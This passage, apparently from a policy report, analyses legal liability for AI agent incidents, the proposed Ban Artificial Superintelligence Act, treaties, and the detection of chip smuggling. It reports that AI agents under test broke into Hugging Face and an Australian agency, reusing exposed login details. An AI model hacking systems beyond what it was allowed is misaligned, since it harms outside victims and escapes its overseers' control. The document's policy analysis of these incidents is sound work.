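Victims can also sue, but the three most obvious claims would each present a different problem for Hugging Face.

| Claim | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(g) of the CFAA | A violation of the CFAA that caused it damage or loss | Somebody must still have intended the access |
| Negligence | Careless testing that caused foreseeable harm | Many states restrict claims for purely financial loss |
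| Product liability | A defective product that caused an injury | OpenAI never sold the model chiefly responsible |

Cohen and colleagues think section 1030(g) could support a claim based on recklessness or foreseeability. But the section only allows lawsuits over violations of the CFAA, so the victim would have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. It also expressly bars claims over negligent software design, which is close to what Hugging Face would allege.

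Negligence fits the facts best. It requires only a failure to take reasonable care, not intent, and OpenAI's own reports would supply much of the evidence. For example, agents had used exposed Hugging Face login details twice in May, although OpenAI has not said when its staff found out. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face shared the blame because its software had flaws. If Hugging Face's only losses were financial, such as investigators' fees, many states would not let it recover them from a company it had no contract with.

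According to Alston & Bird, a recent California law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. Companies can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else caused it.

Product liability usually protects people injured by a defective product, often even if the manufacturer was careful. But courts disagree about whether software is a product, and the model that drove most of the attack was a prototype for internal use. A product liability claim would be more useful to someone harmed by an agent that a developer had sold to a business.

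Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the models to tigers in unlocked cages. But in most of the United States, someone who keeps a wild animal must pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Courts apply a similar rule to a few exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They could extend it to tests of hacking agents, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness, but the rule has mostly covered physical harm.

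### Investigations and lawsuits so far

By early December 2026, no prosecutor in the United States or Australia appeared to have charged any of the companies. The FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director had expressed interest in people who build models for crime, which would not include developers whose test went wrong. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

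Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding answers, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. A coalition of state attorneys general also asked the company for information.

A public interest law group filed the first known lawsuit on 29 September. It argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked a court to prevent further hacking. OpenAI called the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

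California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He avoids the question of criminal intent by making two broad civil claims. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

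California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In the complaint, which names two OpenAI entities as defendants, the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. Still, the order to change its practices is probably the greater threat to OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

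OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had not responded well enough and should have informed those affected much earlier, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. Federal police said they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This reason is odd, since the victim was a government agency and the prime minister had discussed the break-in publicly.

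On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report incidents. So far it has agreed only to consider changing the criminal law.

### Whether liability would make testing safer

OpenAI chose how to run its tests, but Hugging Face suffered part of the damage when they went wrong. Making developers liable for such damage would give them more reason to protect outsiders, for example by isolating a test environment completely or stopping a test after an alert like the one on 27 June.

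Developers might respond by testing less. A developer that keeps safeguards on during tests for fear of a lawsuit may underestimate the capabilities of the model it is about to release. Giving up hacking tests would not have prevented the Medicare incident, because the agent involved was doing ordinary research.

Courts can reduce this problem by judging how well a company contained a test rather than whether it ran one. Testing a dangerous model behind reliable barriers is a justified risk, so it is not reckless. Better containment need not distort the results. OpenAI said the protections in its released products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A developer could run similar monitoring during a test and have it alert staff without blocking the model, so the test would still measure the model's full ability.

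Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a safeguard, what barriers they relied on and who approved the decision, because such a record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. Writing it would also make someone think about the barriers before the test begins. But the same record could help a plaintiff if it shows that a manager understood the risk and accepted it, so some lawyers may prefer their clients to write down less.

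A more worrying effect is that legal action may discourage disclosure. California's case draws on what OpenAI itself told investigators and published. A company that searches its records thoroughly and reports what it finds gives its opponents more evidence than one that never looks. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered might never have known about the intrusions if Anthropic had not checked.

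Yet voluntary disclosure has not worked well. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of its more than 80 incidents public by the time California sued. It told Australia about the Medicare break-in about a month after documenting it. Nobody outside the company knows whether fear of lawsuits contributed to the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

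A duty to report works only if a company expects hiding an incident to cost more than reporting it. If the penalty for a reported incident is $10 million, and outsiders have a one in three chance of discovering a hidden one, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $30 million. Otherwise, a company that cares only about money will stay silent. Three organisations are far too few to estimate the real chance of discovery, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it may be low.

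Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. US law also keeps the official conclusions of air crash investigators out of lawsuits for damages, so that people can help investigators find the cause without affecting who has to pay.

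METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would probably cooperate more readily if plaintiffs could not use the investigators' conclusions in court. The protection should cover only those conclusions and any fine for the incident. If it also prevented victims from using the company's logs or claiming compensation, a developer could run a careless test and avoid paying for the damage by reporting the incident on time.

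## Proposals to make building dangerous AI a crime

California has sued OpenAI over how it tested its agents, and Australia may punish developers that fail to contain their agents. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would make building AI that surpasses people a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, whether or not the system had harmed anyone.

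### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two tests in the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence. The capability test covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and the danger test covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system needs to meet only one of them. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen.

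The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described a broader definition three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, included systems that only match people, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions neither.

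| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds people across most domains |
| Systems just below that level | Included if they "can easily be modified" to reach it | Not mentioned |
| Danger test | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

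Ganglani thinks no current model meets the definition. That is harder to accept for the earlier wording than the later one, because today's models already match an ordinary person at a broad range of written tasks. Both versions leave unclear whether "human" performance means an average person's or an expert's.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan. At the rental prices used earlier to estimate the cost of training a model, that much computing would cost about $14 million, so the threshold would cover many companies besides the few largest.

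The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it was mostly a merger of existing agencies. An AI department would have to compete for specialists with the companies it regulated. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

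After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

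Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly break the law. Junior employees would therefore seem to be safe from prison unless they made the decisions. Ganglani, however, thinks the researchers who build a system could in principle go to prison too.

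Because recklessness is enough, a prosecutor would have to prove only that a manager recognised a serious chance that the system would be superintelligent and went ahead without a good reason, not that the manager knew it would be. A manager who sincerely saw no such chance would not be guilty, even if that belief was foolish.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also confiscate intellectual property and other assets connected to the offence. It would need that power because a dissolved company's creditors would otherwise want to sell its most valuable asset, which might be the banned system.

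Dissolution also punishes people who did nothing wrong, and a court cannot easily undo it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States before prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in March 2002. A jury convicted it that June. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Tom's Guide reports that the bill remains in committee. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

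### Applying the definition to three cases

The pause would stop a leading AI company from training its next model, whether or not the model would be superintelligent, because the training would take far more than 10²⁵ operations. Criminal liability becomes harder to judge once the pause is over and the department has approved the company's plans. Developers can forecast a model's abilities but cannot measure them before the model exists, so the company might not discover that it had built a superintelligence until it tested the model.

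A jury would then have to decide whether the managers had been reckless. If their own researchers had put the chance of superintelligence at 30%, a conviction seems likely. If the estimate had been 1%, the jury would have to decide how much risk is justified, with no guidance from the reported definition. The danger test is even harder to apply, because nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government to see whether it succeeds. Experts would have to infer whether it could from smaller tests of hacking or biology.

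The ban could also discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a forbidden ability can claim ignorance. Prosecutors could argue that avoiding the tests was reckless, but they would first have to find out that the company had skipped them. Protection for prompt reporting, like that planned in Australia, would reduce this problem.

A group that downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals does not make it more capable, so the altered copy would fail the capability test if the original did. The danger test also concerns what a system can do. A model that refuses to plan an attack may still be able to plan one, and if so, its developer would have broken the law before the group altered it.

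The phrase "can easily be modified" would extend the capability test in a similar way. Without it, a developer could keep a model legal by withholding one tool or a last short round of training that anyone could add later. But "easily" needs a limit, such as a sum of money or an amount of computing, because a large company could easily make a $1 million change that most hobbyists couldn't afford.

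The pause might affect the group more than the ban would. By the formula for training costs, retraining a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

This is about one 24,000th of the threshold. Anyone who retrains a large open-weight model at home is developing an advanced system, and so falls under the pause, only if the original developer's training also counts toward the threshold. Some capable models fall below the threshold even with that training included. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula.

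A university experiment can be tens of thousands of times too small for the pause to cover and still cause difficulty. A team might train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and let it rewrite parts of its own code to study how to keep such a process under control. The model would be much less capable than an ordinary chatbot.

Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. If the law bans self-modifying systems of any size, the university team would be breaking it. Many other people would be too, because almost any chatbot can deceive someone. Ganglani points out that even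 using software to try out training settings automatically is a weak form of self-improvement.

A minimum size or an exemption for contained research would spare the university. Either would need careful drafting, because a large company could also call its own work research.

### The arguments over a ban

Supporters mainly argue that developers are losing control of their systems. Sanders's office cited the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It added that major AI companies had promised to halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic. If he is right about the scale, punishment afterward would come too late, for the reasons given in the discussion of deterrence.

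Some people in the AI industry also support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The employees who signed may not be typical of their colleagues.

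Calls for a ban predate the congressional bill. In October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The bill is stricter because its ban would be permanent.

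Vagueness is the main legal objection. In the United States, a criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to estimate that risk. The danger test would require a similar estimate about a catastrophe that has never happened. The bill's recklessness requirement would help it in court, since it protects people who had no idea they were close to breaking the law, but a conscientious manager would still not know at what point the work became illegal.

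A prosecutor could much more easily prove that a company used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model than that it built something cleverer than humanity. An engineer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, and an investigator can check the figure afterwards. The threshold is a crude measure, and the department would have to revise it as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

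Opponents also say that other countries would carry on. President Trump presents AI as a race that the United States is winning, and some people in the technology industry have told Casar they oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The objection has some merit, because the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, trailed the leading closed models by about four months in 2026. If their developers kept up their pace, they would overtake paused American companies well within a year, though they might slow down without American models to learn from.

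Sanders replies that the two governments can negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill would make a worldwide ban official American policy and use export controls to support it. But the domestic pause would start immediately, while an agreement might take years.

A pause would also delay useful systems. Casar says it would not stop all AI, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. Specialised scientific models often need less computing than general ones. ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train in 2024, a tenth of the bill's threshold. The pause would affect general models most. People use these for programming, office work and all kinds of research, and nobody can calculate how much they would lose from a year without better ones.

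Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill may make such an approach easier to pass. Ganglani suggests that an extreme proposal lets politicians present milder rules as the reasonable compromise.

### Crimes of making weapons and image generators

The sponsors say that 20 years in prison is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the main penalty is much heavier. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing or making an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years, and possibly life. A different statute sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a weapons programme run by a terrorist group or by a state the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism.

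| Offence | Mental element | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon (US) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Helping a terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction programme (US) | Wilful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon (US) | Knowledge | Up to life |
| Possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity with no peaceful justification (US) | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
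| Making or possessing the smallpox virus without authority (US) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made for generating child abuse images (UK) | Generally knowledge of what the tool is | Up to 5 years |
| Building artificial superintelligence (proposed, US) | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The proposed offence carries a long sentence but requires a less culpable state of mind than the weapons laws do. The requirement is lower because an AI developer, unlike someone who makes a bomb, may honestly be unsure what he is making. But a person could then get 20 years for building something he hoped and expected would be legal.

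The nuclear offence is comparatively easy to enforce because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are rare, radioactive and hard to produce, and an innocent person is very unlikely to have either at home. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh a factory's stock and compare it with the records.

Biology is harder because many dangerous organisms occur in nature and hospitals study them. Congress solved this problem for smallpox by setting a threshold that a laboratory can check. The offence covers the smallpox virus and any altered version that contains more than 85% of its gene sequence. For most other organisms, the crime depends on a person's purpose, which investigators can badly misjudge. In 2004, police saw laboratory equipment in the Buffalo, New York, home of Steven Kurtz, an artist and professor,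 after his wife died suddenly. Federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism, although the bacteria he kept for his art were harmless. Prosecutors then charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

The chips and electricity used to train a superintelligence are physical, so looking for them is a better way to find violations than examining the model itself. A superintelligence would have no ingredient as distinctive as plutonium. Its weights would be a file of numbers that looks like any other model's, and an investigator would have to run the system to learn what it could do.

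The British offence is more like the ban, since it also concerns software. It is in the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted for creating child abuse images, including a program or a data file. It therefore applies to someone who adapts an image model at home for this purpose and shows it to nobody, even though ordinary hacking law would not cover this.

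Courts should find this offence easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, because the images are already illegal and most people recognise them. The police may find the abuse images used to adapt the model, along with the pictures it produced, but they have to search the right computer first, which usually requires a tip or another investigation. The definition depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for, so it does not cover a general image model just because a criminal could misuse it.

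Even this narrow offence created a legal risk for honest testers, because a developer that tests whether its model can produce such images may commit a crime by doing so. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed to let approved organisations run the tests. A ban on superintelligence would need similar protection for people who test whether a system falls under the ban.

### Fines and court orders

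Other legislators would regulate developers without threatening them with prison. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have the US Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and developers would have to take part before releasing such a system to the public. According to the legislation tracker Congress Docket, the tests would include attempts to break safeguards with sophisticated jailbreaks, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

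The programme would also examine systems that act on their own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains and might modify themselves to escape control. This description resembles the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, but Hawley would use it to decide what to study, where vagueness does much less harm. Hawley's bill went to the Senate commerce committee on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no debate on the Senate floor. The bill will also lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

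A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That would ruin a small company, but it is only 3.65% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. A very large developer might decide to pay, although $1 million a day is the minimum and a court could set a higher fine.

The European Union's AI Act already provides for fines. Ganglani contrasts the 20-year sentence with the highest of these, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. That fine is for forbidden uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models faces at most €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is greater. The Act sets stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Sanders and Casar chose, but does not ban them. The European Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European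 market.

Anthropic has drafted a bill, the AEGIS Act, that would let a court order a developer to pause. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, also takes a regulatory approach.

A court order has more force than a fine alone. In the United States, a judge can hold someone who defies an order in contempt of court and impose further fines or prison. Managers could therefore go to prison without a new criminal law, but only after a judge had told them exactly what to stop doing. Such a specific order largely removes the problem of vagueness. However, the government must discover the project and persuade a judge before the dangerous step, and training a model may take only a few months.

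These powers work well against a company with an office and a bank account, because a court can seize its money if it refuses to pay a fine. The European Commission can keep a foreign company's model off the European market, but it has little power over a company that neither sells in Europe nor owns anything there.

A criminal group that ignores regulators would also ignore their fines, and it would have no charter to revoke. A court can order it to stop only if somebody knows who its members are. The criminal ban would add the power to arrest them, search their premises and request their extradition. Those powers matter if investigators can find the group and the country it operates from cooperates. None of these laws would reach a foreign government that builds such a system.

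### Treaties that would require criminal laws

A treaty could close some of these gaps if it required its members to ban the same conduct. Criminals would then have fewer countries where they could avoid prosecution, and extradition would be easier because the conduct would be a crime in both countries. Supporters of a ban have suggested treaties modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*.

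The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and put all but small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

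The limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, and a training run at the limit would cost about $1.4 million at the rental prices used earlier. It was set low partly because better methods let developers do more with less computing. The limit would forbid anyone to train another model like Llama 3 70B, which many companies run for ordinary work, though people could keep using existing models. The ban on research would also be hard to reconcile with American free-speech law if it extended to publishing ideas.

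States have accepted a duty to pass criminal laws before. The Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit and prevent the making of such weapons on their territory, and the US offence in the table comes from a 1989 law that Congress passed to fulfil that duty. In 2004 the UN Security Council went further with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI would be quicker than a treaty, but it would still depend on the United States and China, which can each veto it.

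When a criminal law adopts a treaty's broad wording, prosecutors may apply it beyond its purpose. Carol Anne Bond spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having a child by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. US prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. A ban on "dangerous AI" could lead to similar cases unless it defined the term narrowly.

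Criminal laws also do little when the government that should enforce them is the offender. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, which helps explain why so much of MIRI's proposal is about checking compliance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat would be hard to believe against a country with nuclear weapons, because carrying it out would be dangerous.

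## Detecting violations through chips, cloud services and model security

A ban on building certain AI systems deters people only if someone can detect violations. Police can rarely watch someone train or alter a model, so they depend on gatekeepers, which are firms that can refuse or report a dangerous customer. Chip sellers, cloud providers, electricity companies and websites that host models each see part of what a developer does. Developers can also watch for people trying to steal the weights of their own models.

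Several firms that each miss most violations can together detect many more than any one of them would alone. If three gatekeepers each notice one violation in five, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice about 49% of violations (1 − 0.8³). But the chances are seldom independent, because someone training a very large model has to deal with most of these firms, while someone altering a downloaded model at home may deal with none.

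### Chip sellers

A chip seller knows who placed an order, its size and its destination. It can also ask for a certificate naming the final user. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) advises companies to identify that user even when the buyer is American. CBS News has since found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

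The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China for national security reasons. A ban on superintelligence would rely on the same sellers and inspectors to detect violations, so the export rules are a useful test of how well they can do it.

OBON, a Bangkok company, bought about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials said Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Start-ups do buy equipment before they have room for it, but a customer spending $2.5 billion could easily show the seller a lease or a power contract.

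The same paperwork would be a much heavier burden for a university laboratory that wants eight chips. A rule could exempt small orders, but smugglers would then split large orders into small ones. Whatever checks a seller makes, it usually can't track the chips once the buyer resells them.

### The chip-smuggling prosecutions

US prosecutors describe much the same method in each of their main cases. A company that looks legitimate buys the chips, false documents hide the real customer, and the chips travel through Southeast Asia to China (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Breaking the export law carries up to 20 years in prison.

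| Case | Quantity alleged or admitted | Main charges | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100 chips exported; agents stopped 50 H200s | Conspiracy to export illegally | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston area | $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, including attempted exports | Smuggling and unlawful export | The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty |
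| Three people linked to Super Micro, a server maker | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a go-between; $510 million of them traced to China | Conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | $300 million of servers | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Owner Greg Lui arrested in October 2026 |

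EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases and reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of them.

Some of the buyers should have looked suspicious. Janford had never completed a property deal. Hao Global had almost no assets, and Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). He described the chips as adapters and ordinary servers on shipping documents. Agents stopped about $100 million of chips from leaving the country.

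The Super Micro case shows how inspections can fail. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers had already gone to China. That December, before a visit by the US Commerce Department, a recording allegedly captured contractor Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Counting boxes and reading stickers was clearly not enough. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed the trick.

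By a rough estimate, these cases cover less than a quarter of the restricted chips smuggled into China, or closer to three quarters if all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went there. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the price was about $35,000 a chip. At that price, the $974 million that Dennis adds up from the four cases would buy about 28,000 chips. US officials think smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted chips into China.

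Even the higher figure would not mean that enforcement worked, because most of those chips arrived before anyone was charged. The prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but the only sentence reported so far was short. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

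Companies have paid larger penalties. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials received a $252 million civil penalty for illegally sending $126 million of machinery to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). A penalty that size would deter a company that made a $63 million profit on such sales if it thought the chance of getting caught was above one in four, but it would not deter a shell company without the assets to pay.

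The government has also changed its position on which chip exports to forbid. In December 2025, the same month prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea, President Trump said he would allow sales of H200 chips to approved customers in China. Hsu had still broken the law, but people may take a ban less seriously when they expect it to be lifted.

### Locating chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require sellers to report chips that had been diverted. It too will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced location software that customers can choose to install.

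One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another computer cannot easily answer for it.

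A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. A chip that never connects to the internet does not reply, and a smuggler who extracted the secret key could answer from anywhere. Regular checks would still have made it much harder to pass off 2,107 dummies as working servers.

Lawful owners worry that a chip that reports its location could also leak other information or let a foreign government switch it off. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over such fears, and the company denied that its chips had any hidden controls. A system that reveals only a chip's rough location and cannot disable it would address some of these concerns.

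### Cloud providers and electricity use

Someone who rents chips from a cloud provider does not need to smuggle them. The provider knows the customer's account details, how they pay, how many chips they use and for how long. It usually doesn't look at what the chips are calculating, and honest customers with medical records or trade secrets would object if it did. A customer who rents eight chips for a weekend doesn't stand out the way one who rents a thousand for six months does.

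In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order underlying the reporting requirement.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The rule applies worldwide and also covers data centres that start serving such customers after buying their chips. Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Those already serving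 restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Lui's shipments to Malaysia and Singapore had needed no licence when they left the United States, so their paperwork did not look suspicious.

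The limit for data centres equals the full power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed in the earlier estimate of training costs, 750 chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. A company willing to wait that long could therefore train a large model without exceeding the limit.

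The rule would catch few ordinary criminals because it is based on a company's location and ownership. A fraudster renting eight chips in his own name may pass easily. General identity checks would cover him, but they would also affect every student and small business that rents a chip. As with AI accounts, they would not stop anyone using a stolen identity. A reasonable compromise would be to verify only customers who rent more than a certain amount.

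Electricity use can also help reveal large groups of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of cooling and other equipment, so the 115,000 chips would need around 160 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. But a thousand chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, and the electricity company can't tell whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or mining cryptocurrency.

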